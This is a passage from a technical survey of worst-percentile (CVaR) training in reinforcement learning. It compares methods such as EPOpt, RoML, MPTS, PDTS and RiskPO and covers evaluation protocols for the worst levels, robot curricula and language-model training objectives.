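With 24 runs for the bandit and 24 for training, an iteration takes 48 runs instead of 240, or 80% fewer. The bandit's runs can't be used for training because they aren't a representative sample of the tail.

That figure comes from a calculation, while the experiments used between 30 and 80 runs per iteration. When only torso mass varied, 60 runs were enough for the hopper to maintain its return over the whole range, but 30 left one unstable region. For the half-cheetah, 30 were enough. When both mass and friction varied, 60 runs gave good returns almost everywhere in both tasks. Narayanaswami and colleagues compared these policies with the published EPOpt results and didn't retrain EPOpt. Their code also estimated the value of actions differently from EPOpt's, so the comparison doesn't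 isolate the effect of the bandit.

They checked the bandit's choices directly. If it selected the worst 10% perfectly, the easiest environment it chose would be at the 10th percentile. In the hopper task, the median for that easiest environment was between the 12th and 15th percentiles, depending on the number of runs, but one selection included an environment at the 98th percentile.

A polynomial becomes impractical as parameters are added. A fourth-degree polynomial has 5 coefficients for one parameter, 15 for two, 70 for all four of the hopper's parameters, and 1,001 for ten. The bandit also starts from scratch in every iteration, although the policy has hardly changed since the last one.

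### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method keeps what it has learned in the form of a sampling distribution. The designer chooses a family of distributions D_φ that includes the source distribution as one member, D_φ₀. After each batch, the method picks the member that makes the low-return environments most likely:

$$\phi \;\leftarrow\; \arg\max_{\phi'} \sum_{i:\,R_i\le q} w_i \log D_{\phi'}(p_i), \qquad w_i=\frac{D_{\phi_0}(p_i)}{D_{\phi}(p_i)}$$

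Here R_i is the return in the environment with parameters p_i, and q is a cut-off. For a normal distribution, this means taking the weighted mean and variance of the parameters in the low-return environments.

The weights w_i correct for the altered sampling. Suppose slippery floors make up 10% of the source distribution but 50% of the current samples. Each slippery run has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and every other run has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. In a batch of 240, the 120 slippery runs have a combined weight of 24, which is 10% of the batch's total weight. The program can therefore estimate the ε-quantile of the original distribution while sampling mostly hard environments.

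Greenberg and colleagues first used this sampler in CeSoR, alongside soft risk. In a test without an agent, they sampled numbers between 0 and 1 and treated each number as its own return. The worst 10% of the uniform source distribution had a mean of 0.05, and the mean of the samples fell from 0.5 to about that level within two updates. In the driving task, where the leading car brakes hard in only 0.2% of its actions, the sampler learned to produce more emergency stops and turns. For most of training, the average sampled run was about as bad as the worst 1% of ordinary runs.

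RoML (Robust Meta RL), the main algorithm in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, applies the same sampler to environment CVaR. It works on top of any existing algorithm for meta-reinforcement learning, in which the agent has several episodes to adapt to each new environment. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw most of the environments from D_φ and the rest from the source distribution. In the robot tests, the rest was 20%.
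2. Run the policy in each environment, and train on all the runs.
3. Use the weights to estimate the ε-quantile of returns under the source distribution.
4. Find the return that separates the lowest fifth of the current batch.
5. Take the higher of these two returns as the cut-off q, and refit φ.

At first, the lowest fifth of the samples sets the cut-off, because too few environments lie in the true tail for a reliable fit. As the samples become harder, the lowest fifth drops below the original ε-quantile, which then becomes the cut-off. Without this switch, the distribution would keep moving towards the single worst environment.

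Because RoML doesn't apply the weights to the policy update, it maximises the mean return under its current mix of environments. This mean equals CVaR only if the mix matches the tail exactly, which most families of distributions can't do. A beta distribution, for example, can favour low values but can't exclude high ones.

### Tests of RoML

Greenberg and colleagues first compared RoML with CVaR-ML, the basic algorithm described earlier, which trains only on the lowest-scoring environments. In their test, an agent could reach its goal by a short route over a bridge or by a longer, safer one. Rain made the bridge slippery, and its intensity varied between environments. At ε = 0.01, both algorithms learned the long route, but RoML learned it much faster. Both were built on VariBAD, which maximises the mean return. VariBAD's agent took the bridge and occasionally fell off. Once RoML's agent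 avoided the bridge, rain no longer affected its return, and the sampling distribution drifted back towards the original.

The larger test used 12 families of simulated robot tasks at ε = 0.05. Each family used a half-cheetah, a humanoid or a four-legged "ant" and varied the targets, body masses or other physical properties. RoML ran on top of VariBAD in all 12 families and a second algorithm, PEARL, in the six half-cheetah families. It raised the CVaR in all 18 comparisons and the mean in five. The table shows four of the half-cheetah families, with 30 training runs per method.

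| What varies | CVaR: VariBAD | CVaR: CVaR-ML | CVaR: RoML | Mean: VariBAD | Mean: CVaR-ML | Mean: RoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed | −202 | −897 | −184 | −82 | −574 | −95 |
| Mass | 1,072 | 38 | 1,259 | 1,558 | 113 | 1,581 |
| Mass, head size and damping | 835 | 76 | 935 | 1,616 | 193 | 1,582 |
| Ten physical properties | 1,126 | 120 | 1,227 | 1,893 | 263 | 1,819 |

CVaR-ML failed in every half-cheetah family, even with much longer training. Greenberg and colleagues suggest this may be because its effective batch was only a twentieth of the usual size. RoML kept the whole batch and the same settings.

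Some of the 18 improvements are less convincing than others. Adding RoML to PEARL raised the CVaR in one of the ten-property families from 1,140 to 1,141, far less than the variation between training runs. When mass, head size and damping varied, RoML raised PEARL's CVaR by 1% but lowered its mean by 13%, a trade-off few engineers would accept.

The sampler also has to adapt as the policy changes. Greenberg and colleagues tried a simpler version that ran 100 environments at the start, kept the worst five, and trained on those from then on. In one family of environments that varied in ten properties, its CVaR was 1,340, against 1,536 for VariBAD and 1,697 for RoML. Five environments may be too few, but a list made at the start also can't include those that become hard later.

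### Hard environments at both ends

The cross-entropy method can only find tails that its family of distributions can describe. For torso mass, RoML used a beta distribution whose only adjustable parameter was its mean. Suppose the half-cheetah does badly with both the lightest and the heaviest torsos. These masses average to the middle of the range, so the best fit is the original uniform distribution. RoML would then optimize the ordinary mean return, even though it had correctly identified the hard environments.

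A family with two peaks would solve this problem, but the designer would have to know in advance to use one. Computing the weights also requires a formula for each environment's probability under the source distribution. A designer who has only a collection of recorded road layouts, for example, has no such formula and no obvious family for shifting probability between layouts.

### Predicting difficulty from training history

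A network can predict which environments are hard without a family of distributions or a formula for the source distribution, as long as the program can sample candidates from the source distribution. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, MPTS, in *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*. After each iteration, MPTS updates a small network on the latest pairs of environment parameters and returns. The network then predicts the return for each environment in a large pool of B̂ candidates and estimates its own uncertainty. MPTS scores candidates higher when the predicted return is low or the prediction is uncertain, and trains on the B candidates with the highest scores.

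If the predictions were perfect and uncertainty had no influence, this would select the worst B of B̂ random environments. The ratio of the two numbers therefore plays the role of ε:

$$\varepsilon \;\approx\; \frac{B}{\hat B}$$

A pool twice the size of the batch corresponds to ε = 0.5, and a pool ten times the size to ε = 0.1. EPOpt would have to run every environment in the pool, whereas MPTS only makes predictions for them, which takes very little computation. The true ε is less certain, however, because wrong predictions and the preference for uncertain environments both add easier ones to the batch.

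Wang and colleagues tested the method on the Ergo-Reacher robot arm and on a lunar lander with varying engine strength. The correlation between predicted and actual returns was about 0.4 for the arm. For the lander, it rose above 0.6 and then settled near 0.3. These figures cover only the selected environments, which were all supposed to be hard, so they probably understate how well the network separates hard environments from easy ones.

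In the worst 10% of lander environments, agents trained with MPTS, which used these predictions, earned over 20% more than agents trained for the mean. Agents trained by filtering on actual returns did worse than those trained for the mean, which Wang and colleagues attribute to repeated sampling of unsolvable environments. MPTS also sampled weak engines more often, but early in training it still sampled engines of every strength.

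### Too large a pool

Screening a very large pool takes little compute, but it can make the selected environments too similar. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Fast and Robust* that in a simulated walking task with a varying target speed, MPTS collapsed when the pool was eight times the batch size, with its samples concentrated in a narrow range. They also proved that if difficulty has a single peak and the batch size is fixed, the probability that every selected environment lies close to that peak approaches 1 as the pool grows.

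Suppose torso mass is uniform between 3 and 9, heavier torsos are harder, and the batch contains 10 environments. With a pool of 20, the selected masses range from about 6 to 9. With a pool of 640, they all lie between about 8.9 and 9. The ratio of batch size to pool size, B/B̂, is then 1/64, so training is close to max-min and uses ten nearly identical torsos. The policy may get worse with light torsos, and the network has no new data that would reveal it.

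Qu and colleagues therefore proposed PDTS (Posterior and Diversity Synergized Task Sampling), which scores the batch as a whole:

$$\text{score} \;=\; \sum_{i}\hat\ell_i \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i,j}\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum is the predicted difficulty of the selected environments, and the second rewards differences between their parameters. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Finding the best batch exactly is NP-hard, so PDTS uses a fast approximation. It also replaces the separate bonus for uncertainty with random sampling. In each iteration, it samples one plausible set of predictions and selects environments as if they were correct, so it sometimes tries environments whose difficulty is uncertain.

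With a pool 64 times the batch size, PDTS had better returns in the worst 10% than training for the mean in three simulated control tasks. The improvement was at least 8% in every task and reached 73% in the lunar lander. In two of the tasks, PDTS also needed fewer training steps to match the best average return that mean training achieved. Qu and colleagues then ran PDTS, MPTS and RoML on top of PEARL in two half-cheetah families from the RoML tests and measured CVaR at ε = 0.05.

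| What varies | PEARL | RoML | MPTS | PDTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, head size and damping | 847 | 855 | 945 | 993 |
| Mass | 1,118 | 1,197 | 1,209 | 1,296 |

The PEARL and RoML scores are close to those in the original RoML tests, which makes the comparison more credible, though it covers only two tasks. PDTS gives up a clear objective for these results. Its batch is neither the worst 1/64 of environments nor a sample from any stated tail, and λ can't be interpreted as a share of environments.

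### Predictions one update behind

These networks learn from returns that the policy earned before its latest update. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, showed that this delay adds an error that more data can't remove. Their bound on the average prediction error has two parts:

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \underbrace{\sqrt{e_{\text{fit}}}}_{\text{imperfect fit}} \;+\; \underbrace{L\,\eta\,G}_{\text{delay}}$$

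The first part shrinks as the network gets more data, down to the limit of what the network can represent. In the second, η is the learning rate, G bounds the size of the gradient, and L measures how quickly returns can change with the policy's weights. Their product is the most a return can change in one update.

A small change can reverse a ranking. Suppose the hopper earns 1,000 with a heavy torso and 1,100 with a light one, so the program selects heavy torsos. After the update, it earns 1,200 with the heavy torso and 1,080 with the light one. Light torsos are now harder, but the network still ranks heavy ones as worse. Such reversals are especially likely here because the policy has just practised in the environments where the network predicted the lowest returns.

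Wen and colleagues trained their network to predict a candidate environment's return after the next update, given the latest batch of environments and their returns. The network learns from the last three pairs of consecutive batches, using the earlier batch in each pair to predict returns in the later one and giving older pairs less weight. These batches come from past training, so the network needs no extra runs. If it captures the direction in which returns are moving, the delay error becomes proportional to η² instead of η. The proof assumes this condition, so experiments have to test whether the network meets it.

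The table gives CVaR for the two domain randomisation tasks, averaged over ten training runs. Filtering means ranking environments by their actual returns.

| Method | Lunar lander, worst half | Lunar lander, worst 10% | Ergo-Reacher, worst half | Ergo-Reacher, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for the mean | 243.0 | 185.5 | 83.8 | 70.1 |
| Filtering | 184.2 | 96.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |
| MPTS | 268.5 | 251.8 | 84.7 | 75.7 |
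| One-step-ahead predictor | 285.3 | 265.8 | 86.5 | 78.3 |

The new predictor ranked environments more accurately than MPTS throughout training and produced the best CVaR in both tasks. It also did best in three meta-reinforcement learning tasks, except for the worst 10% in one of them, where filtering was slightly better. In a walking task, training with the predictor took 8% longer than training for the mean, while filtering took 34% longer. In the lunar lander, MPTS still did worse than the predictor when given the same three-batch history, so most of the gain seems to come from predicting ahead. The same kind of predictor can also choose prompts for training language models.

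The table's results are weaker evidence about filtering than they appear. In the protocol of Wang and colleagues, which Wen and colleagues adopted, filtering runs twice as many environments as it needs and keeps the worse half, so it trains at ε = 0.5, although the test also measures performance on the worst 10%. Some of these researchers also developed MPTS, PDTS and the new predictor, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

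Every method here works only if an environment's parameters can be used to predict how hard it is. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes difficulty varies smoothly with the parameters. That is plausible for mass or friction, but in a maze, moving one wall can make an easy level unsolvable. If most of the bad runs are caused by chance events that the designer can't set, the program can't predict them from the parameters and still has to run many environments to find the worst outcomes.

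## Does training on the worst fraction beat simpler methods, and how is that measured?

Training on the worst fraction has beaten training for the mean in some tasks and lost to it in others, and simpler changes to training can matter more than either. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared fourteen ways of choosing training terrain for five walking robots. On three of the robots, easy terrain alone gave about 90% of the best method's gain over ordinary domain randomisation, measured on the worst quarter of test levels. But none of the fourteen methods trains on a worst-percentile objective. Most of the evidence has a similar gap, because researchers often report averages after training on the tail, or report tail scores for methods trained on a different objective.

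### A test on the worst levels

Researchers who design automatic curricula used to test their agents on a few hand-made levels. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, objected that such levels are arbitrary and don't show how an agent copes with its worst cases. They proposed measuring CVaR directly:

1. Sample 10,000 random levels that have a solution.
2. Run the trained policy 10 times on each level.
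3. Rank the levels by success rate and keep the lowest fraction ε.
4. Run the policy again on those levels, and report its success rate in the new runs.

They repeat this for five or ten separately trained policies per method and for many values of ε. The result estimates environment CVaR, where each level is an environment and the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

### Why the levels need a second set of runs

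Suppose a policy succeeds half the time on every level. Its worst 25% of levels are no harder than the others, so the correct score is 0.5. With four runs per level, chance alone leaves one level in 16 with no successes and one level in four with a single success. The lowest quarter then consists of the 6.25% of levels with no successes and another 18.75% with one success in four runs. Their recorded success rate is

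$$\frac{0.0625\times 0+0.1875\times 0.25}{0.25}\;\approx\;0.19$$

Gilewicz and colleagues got the same figure in a simulation with 2,000 levels. When they ranked the levels on one set of runs and scored them on another, the result was 0.49.

Ten runs per level reduce the error but don't remove it. The same policy would score 0.30 on its worst 25% of levels and 0.09 on its worst 1%.

This error can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a rival policy always fails on 17.5% of levels and always succeeds on the rest. Its true score for the worst 25% is 0.3, and scoring on the same runs also gives 0.3 because its results don't depend on luck. The rival would appear to beat the first policy by 0.30 to 0.19, although its true score is 0.2 lower than the first policy's.

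Rutherford and colleagues use a second round of runs to avoid the problem. Gilewicz and colleagues use cross-fitting, which gets more out of the same data. They run every level in two passes of four runs each, then rank the levels on one pass and score them on the other. They then swap the passes and average the two scores.

Fresh runs have an error of their own, in the opposite direction. They measure success correctly on the selected levels, but with few runs the selection includes some levels that aren't really among the worst. Suppose a quarter of levels have a true success rate of 0.3 and the rest 0.7, so the correct score for the worst 25% is 0.3. The expected results are:

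| Runs per level for ranking | Score from the same runs | Correct score | Score from fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

On average, the correct score for a set of levels lies between the two estimates. Scoring levels on the same runs used to rank them tends to give too low a score, because the selected levels have the lowest recorded results, which can't be higher than those of the truly worst levels. Fresh runs tend to give too high a score, since they estimate the true success rate of the selected levels, and that can't be lower than the rate of the same number of truly worst levels. Reporting both estimates therefore shows how much the ranking noise matters, and more runs per level bring them closer together.

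### Which levels to include

The protocol leaves out unsolvable levels, because enough of them would fill the tail and give every method a score of 0. A path check can find such levels in a maze, but rough terrain has no equivalent, so for their hardest levels Gilewicz and colleagues also report results on a subset they call solvable. A level counts as solvable if any policy trained for that robot, by any method, succeeded on it at least once. They identify these levels on one pass and score them on the other, for the same reason as before. The subset depends on which policies were included, so a new method that solves harder terrain would add levels to it and probably lower the older methods' scores.

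Each method is also scored on its own list of worst levels. Suppose one robot fails in narrow corridors and another on long detours. If both were tested only on narrow corridors, the second robot would look robust. Separate lists give each policy the score that CVaR defines, but the two scores then come from different levels, so comparing them can't show whether one policy is better on every level.

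Rutherford and colleagues therefore add a level-by-level comparison, counting how many levels one method solves more often than another. Luck affects this count too. With 40 runs per method on each level, as in Gilewicz and colleagues' experiments, two identical policies that succeed half the time would still differ by about 9 percentage points on a typical level. Gilewicz and colleagues report the difference expected from chance alone next to the observed one.

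### EPOpt against ordinary training

Packer, Gao and colleagues ran a broad early test of EPOpt in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), with versions that used EPOpt and with a method that trains a policy to adapt from experience. The six simulated tasks included the hopper and the half-cheetah. Agents trained with fixed or random physical parameters, and were tested on parameters inside and outside the training range. Overall, ordinary PPO and A2C generalised better than the EPOpt versions and the adaptive method.

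The test measured the share of successful runs, which is an average, so EPOpt could have scored lower and still done better on the worst runs. Later experiments make this explanation less likely, since EPOpt also lost on the worst-10% return in three of Jiang and colleagues' six tasks. But the objective may not be the cause of these losses, because RoML, which trains on all its runs, raised the CVaR in all 18 comparisons described earlier.

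### Max-min training and adversarial diffusion

M2TD3 (2022) trains for the single worst environment in a range that the designer sets. It is an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates the return. Foffano and colleagues used it as a baseline for adversarial diffusion, their method for training on low-return runs from a learned model.

A diffusion model generates a run by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. In adversarial diffusion, a second network predicts the return of the partly finished run, and each step shifts the run's states to lower this prediction. The dual form's budget of 1/ε applies to the whole run, so Foffano and colleagues give each of the N denoising steps an equal share, a factor of (1/ε)^(1/N). At ε = 0.1 and 100 steps, that is about 1.023 per step. Their proof covers only the centre of each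 step's distribution. Samples further out can exceed the per-step limit, so the budget is met only approximately.

The generated runs are also short. Each starts from a state the agent has actually visited and lasts 10 time steps, while a full hopper run can last 1,000. The policy therefore trains on bad short stretches of behaviour, which don't necessarily come from the runs with the worst total returns.

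All methods had 1.5 million steps of experience. The table gives average returns with the standard physical settings. PolyGRAD is the diffusion method that adversarial diffusion extends by steering towards low returns. CPPO adds a constraint on CVaR to PPO.

| Method | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker | Reacher | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diffusion | 3,280 | 4,126 | 4,358 | −4.0 | 1,000 |
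| PolyGRAD | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 | −4.5 | 1,000 |
| M2TD3 | 362 | 3,117 | 2,948 | −21.3 | 635 |
| CPPO | 2,596 | 2,173 | 2,164 | −6.1 | 980 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 2,316 | 2,429 | 2,385 | −15.8 | 1,000 |
| PPO | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 | −5.2 | 1,000 |
| TRPO | 3,270 | 2,015 | 3,091 | −6.2 | 961 |

These figures show that training for the worst cases did not lower adversarial diffusion's returns under normal conditions. The comparison is less fair to M2TD3 and to PPO with domain randomisation, which were trained to handle wide ranges of mass and friction. When Foffano and colleagues changed the physics, adversarial diffusion matched or beat the other methods in most tests.

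The comparison with PolyGRAD comes closest to isolating the effect of training on bad runs. In the half-cheetah, PolyGRAD alone accounts for about 86% of adversarial diffusion's advantage over PPO, and the remaining difference is smaller than PolyGRAD's standard error. The evidence for the steering is stronger in the walker, where it added 869 to the return. Under changed physics, adversarial diffusion was clearly more robust than PolyGRAD in several tests. CPPO, the other method with a CVaR term, did no better than plain PPO in four of the five tasks under standard physics.

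Adversarial diffusion is also slow to train. It took 3 days and 20 hours on a data-centre GPU, compared with about half an hour for PPO and two to three and a half hours for M2TD3 on a laptop. Foffano and colleagues therefore gave the faster methods twice as much experience. M2TD3 then beat adversarial diffusion in the walker under changed physics, but it still failed to learn the hopper. Adversarial diffusion did as well or better in most other cases. An engineer with a fast simulator could give PPO or M2TD3 far more than twice the experience in the same time, so the result matters most where experience is scarce.

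### Curricula scored by CVaR

Rutherford and colleagues used their protocol to test Sampling For Learnability (SFL), which trains on levels the agent solves only some of the time. SFL scores each level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on that level. The score is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for levels the agent always or never solves. In JaxNav, a simulated robot navigation task, SFL tested 5,000 random levels at a time, kept the 100 highest-scoring ones, and trained on those for 50 updates before sampling again.

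With one robot in JaxNav, SFL had a higher CVaR than domain randomisation and the regret-based curricula over a wide range of ε. All the methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels, so comparing means would not have shown the difference. SFL also did best on the worst levels of Minigrid, a set of grid mazes. On easier mazes, with at most 30 wall blocks instead of 60, the methods were nearly equal even on the worst levels.

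One of the methods compared with SFL in JaxNav nearly trained on the worst fraction of levels, which SFL itself doesn't do. Rutherford and colleagues replaced SFL's score with 1 − p, where p is the success rate, and gave this version only solvable levels. They call it perfect regret because the failure rate equals the regret in a solvable level that ends in either success or failure. This score also selects the levels with the lowest success rates, so with SFL's settings it would train on the worst 100 of 5,000 levels, which is in effect a worst-percentile objective with ε = 0.02.

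This version was the only one to match SFL on both the CVaR test and a set of hand-made levels. The same score did poorly when levels could be unsolvable, because it selected those first. Training on the worst fraction can therefore work very well in this task, but only with a reliable test for solvability.

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, approached the choice of levels as an optimisation problem. Their method, NCC, keeps a probability for every level in a buffer. One update raises the probability of levels with high scores, and another improves the policy on levels drawn with those probabilities. The objective also includes a bonus for spreading the probabilities widely. For a fixed policy, the best probabilities are

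$$y_i \;\propto\; e^{\,s_i/\beta}$$

where s_i is the score of level i and β sets the size of the bonus. If the score were the negative of the return, this would be a smooth relative of the CVaR adversary, with a penalty on concentration in place of a hard limit of 1/ε. The experiments used other scores, such as regret and learnability, so NCC does not train on CVaR either.

Monette and colleagues proved that training reaches a policy that small changes can't improve, provided the scores are directly opposed to the agent's return. Guarantees for earlier curricula applied only if training converged. The proof by Monette and colleagues assumes a fixed buffer of levels and a simple policy gradient, whereas the practical version usually replaces levels during training and uses PPO.

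Under the CVaR protocol, NCC with exact regret clearly outperformed every other method in Minigrid, including SFL. In two harder environments, the CVaR results roughly followed the ordinary ones. NCC did best with learnability in one and roughly matched a version of SFL in the other. Exact regret was available only in Minigrid, so its success there may not carry over to robots.

### Fourteen curricula on five quadrupeds

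Gilewicz and colleagues moved the comparison from mazes to simulated four-legged robots: W01-TEK, Go1, Go2, Barkour and Spot. Eight numbers, including slope, stair height and gap width, describe each level. A difficulty setting d scales the terrain from flat (d = 0) to its full form (d = 1). A run succeeds if the robot never falls and ends far enough from its starting point. The policy can't see the terrain. All fourteen methods train the policy with PPO for the same number of steps, with five training runs for each method on each robot.

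Three of the methods are forms of domain randomisation, one with full-difficulty terrain, one with only easy terrain (d = 0.1) and one with a mix of all difficulties. Another method adapts the terrain curriculum that Gilewicz and colleagues call the de facto standard for legged robots. It makes a terrain harder after at least half of the robots on it succeed, and easier if they cover less than half the distance they should. This is almost the opposite of a worst-percentile objective. The other methods include SFL, ACCEL and PAIRED, which trains a network to propose levels with high estimated regret.

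The table shows cross-fitted success rates, in percent, on the worst 25% of random levels at d = 0.25.

| Training levels | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full difficulty | 84.6 | 27.4 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 10.9 |
| Easy only | 89.3 | 60.4 | 27.1 | 48.4 | 10.3 |
| Mixed difficulty | 90.3 | 59.7 | 19.9 | 25.1 | 11.6 |
| Terrain curriculum | 88.0 | 60.9 | 28.9 | 51.9 | 11.6 |
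| SFL | 86.4 | 39.9 | 17.1 | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| ACCEL | 90.0 | 50.1 | 21.5 | 45.4 | 12.5 |
| PAIRED | 81.3 | 20.5 | 9.8 | 14.6 | 12.3 |

The highest score on Go1 was 63.7, from a version of ACCEL that favours levels where returns are rising. Ordinary domain randomisation scored 36.3 points lower, but switching it from full-difficulty to easy terrain, with no other change, recovered 33.0 of those points, or about 90%. The share was also about 90% on Go2 and Barkour, and about 70% on W01-TEK. Easy terrain didn't help on Spot.

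Part of this gain comes from the choice of test, because levels at d = 0.25 are much closer to the easy training terrain than to the full-difficulty terrain. But ordinary domain randomisation was not among the best methods even on full-difficulty levels, which it trains on. Many of those levels are probably too hard for the robot to learn anything from. A worst-percentile objective applied to the same terrain would spend even more of the training on the levels that are too hard.

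For W01-TEK, the worst-25% scores are almost the same as the average scores, and a few are slightly higher (84.6 against 84.5 for ordinary domain randomisation), which would be impossible for a true CVaR. Either these levels hardly differ in difficulty for this robot, or four runs are too few to rank them.

No method was best in all 20 combinations of robot and test set. The terrain curriculum was best, or statistically tied for best, in 13 of them, ACCEL in 11, and ordinary domain randomisation in none. A variant of PAIRED in which two agents imitate each other had the highest average on every Spot test but solved only 0.2% of the random levels on Go2. Each method had five training runs and there was no correction for the many comparisons, so some of these rankings are likely due to chance.

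The last tests used structured terrain, such as regular stairs, trenches and waves, that no method had trained on. The table shows which method scored highest on each measure for the four robots other than Spot.

| Robot | Average, random levels | Worst 25%, random levels | Average, held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | ACCEL with growing terrain | ACCEL with growing terrain | ACCEL with growing terrain |
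| Go1 | ACCEL with rising returns | ACCEL with rising returns | Terrain curriculum |
| Go2 | Terrain curriculum | Terrain curriculum | ACCEL |
| Barkour | Terrain curriculum | Terrain curriculum | SFL |

On these robots, the method with the best average score also had the best worst-25% score, but on three of them a different method did best on held-out terrain. SFL was far behind on Barkour's random levels but led on its held-out terrain, with 45.2%. A tail score on familiar levels therefore can't replace a test on unfamiliar ones.

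Training on easy terrain also improved held-out performance less, accounting for about half of the best method's gain over ordinary domain randomisation on Go1 and about a quarter on Go2 and Barkour.

### Training goals and test measures

Only some of these methods train on a CVaR objective:

| Method | What training emphasises | Main measure in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| EPOpt | Worst fraction of runs | Success rate |
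| M2TD3 | Single worst environment | Average return |
| Adversarial diffusion | CVaR of short generated runs | Average return at each physical setting |
| RoML | CVaR over environments | CVaR and average return |
| SFL | Levels the agent sometimes solves | CVaR and success rate |
| NCC | High regret or learnability | CVaR and success rate |
| The fourteen quadruped curricula | Varies, but never CVaR | CVaR and success rate |

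The high CVaR scores of SFL and NCC show that a method can improve the tail without training on it. They don't show that such a method beats a well-designed worst-percentile method, because the tests included none apart from the version of SFL with perfect regret. Researchers could test RoML's sampler for this comparison on the quadruped benchmark without changing the robots or the tests, because the benchmark accepts any method that works by proposing levels.

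### What robot engineers optimise now

Robot-learning pipelines still mostly maximise the average return over randomised environments. The terrain curriculum for legged robots changes which terrain the robot practises on, but the policy update still maximises the average return on that terrain. Cha and colleagues trained their humanoid for average performance in 2026. A recent exception is Zeng and Dixit's work, which trained a four-legged robot with a constraint on CVaR.

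Yonezawa and colleagues (2026) also maximised average return when training their powertrain controller, but they added a test at the extremes. In their design, a conventional controller built for the standard parameter values supplies a basic action, and the learned policy adds a correction of limited size. They tested it on 100 random sets of parameters and on all 256 combinations of the lowest and highest values of six physical parameters and two target levels. The table shows the average tracking error, where lower is better.

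| Controller | Random parameters | Extreme combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional only | 0.65 | 1.67 |
| Learned only, with domain randomisation | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| Both together | 0.70 | 1.09 |

The conventional controller was slightly better on random parameters, but the combination's error was about a third lower at the extremes. Yonezawa and colleagues got this robustness from the controller's design and the randomised training, without a tail objective. They also ran the controller on a physical test bench without further tuning.

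Testing the extreme combinations is easy when there are few parameters, but it doesn't measure CVaR. Under a continuous source distribution, these exact combinations have zero probability, and the worst performance may occur at parameter values between them. The reported figure is also an average over all 256 combinations, so it could hide very large errors in a few of them. The same simulations could be used to calculate the mean error over the worst 10% of random parameter sets.

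## How is the idea used to train language models?

Researchers apply a worst-percentile objective to a language model by treating a prompt as the environment and a sampled answer as the run. The return is a single score for the finished answer. In mathematics and programming, the score usually comes from a checker, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For open-ended requests, it comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer.

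Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The worst fraction can then consist of prompts, or of the answers to each prompt:

$$\text{worst prompts:}\;\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon\big(\mathbb{E}_{y}[r(x,y)]\big), \qquad \text{worst answers:}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(r(x,y))\big]$$

One objective is environment CVaR. Another takes the worst answers to each prompt and averages over all prompts, so easy prompts count as much as hard ones.

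The worst-answer objective is a poor training goal when answers are scored only as right or wrong. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the CVaR of its scores is 1 − (1 − p)/ε, or 0 if that is negative. At ε = 0.2, raising p from 0.1 to 0.7 therefore leaves the CVaR at 0, while raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it from 0 to 0.5. The objective works better with the graded scores of a reward model.

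### RiskPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train on checked answers. It samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average score from each answer's score, and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely training makes that answer. If all the answers to a prompt are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient.

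Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, replace the mean with an objective that gives extra weight to the worst 20% of outcomes, ordinary weight to the next 60% and none to the best 20%:

$$(1+\omega)\int_0^{0.2}\mathrm{VaR}_u\,du+\int_{0.2}^{0.8}\mathrm{VaR}_u\,du \;=\; 0.2\,\omega\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2}+0.8\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.8}$$

Here ω sets the extra weight. Regrouping the integrals gives the right-hand side, a weighted sum of two worst-percentile objectives, at ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.8.

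A single answer has only two possible scores, so ties would make these quantiles almost useless. RiskPO therefore draws five questions, samples several answers to each, and deals the answers into bundles that contain one answer per question. A bundle's score R is its number of correct answers. The algorithm keeps running estimates of the 20% quantile, a, and the 80% quantile, b. Each bundle's advantage then simplifies to

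$$A \;=\; -\,\omega\,(a-R)^+ \;-\; (b-R)^+$$

Suppose the model answers every question correctly half the time and ω = 1. The quantiles are then 2 and 3.

| Correct answers in the bundle | Share of bundles | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | −5 |
| 1 | 16% | −3 |
| 2 | 31% | −1 |
| 3 to 5 | 50% | 0 |

With one question per bundle, the quantiles would be 0 and 1. No answer scores below 0, so ω would have no effect.

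All five answers in a bundle share its advantage, so training also makes correct answers in a bad bundle less likely. This limits the useful size of a bundle. On two easier mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 65.8% with single questions, 68.3% with bundles of five and 66.7% with bundles of ten.

Bundling, which Ren and colleagues present as a way to avoid zero gradients on hard questions, only partly avoids them. If the model never solves a question, the bundle's score doesn't depend on which wrong answer it contains, and the updates from that question cancel out on average. Bundling can help with questions the model solves occasionally, because making wrong answers less likely leaves more probability for correct ones.

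### Overconfidence and exploration

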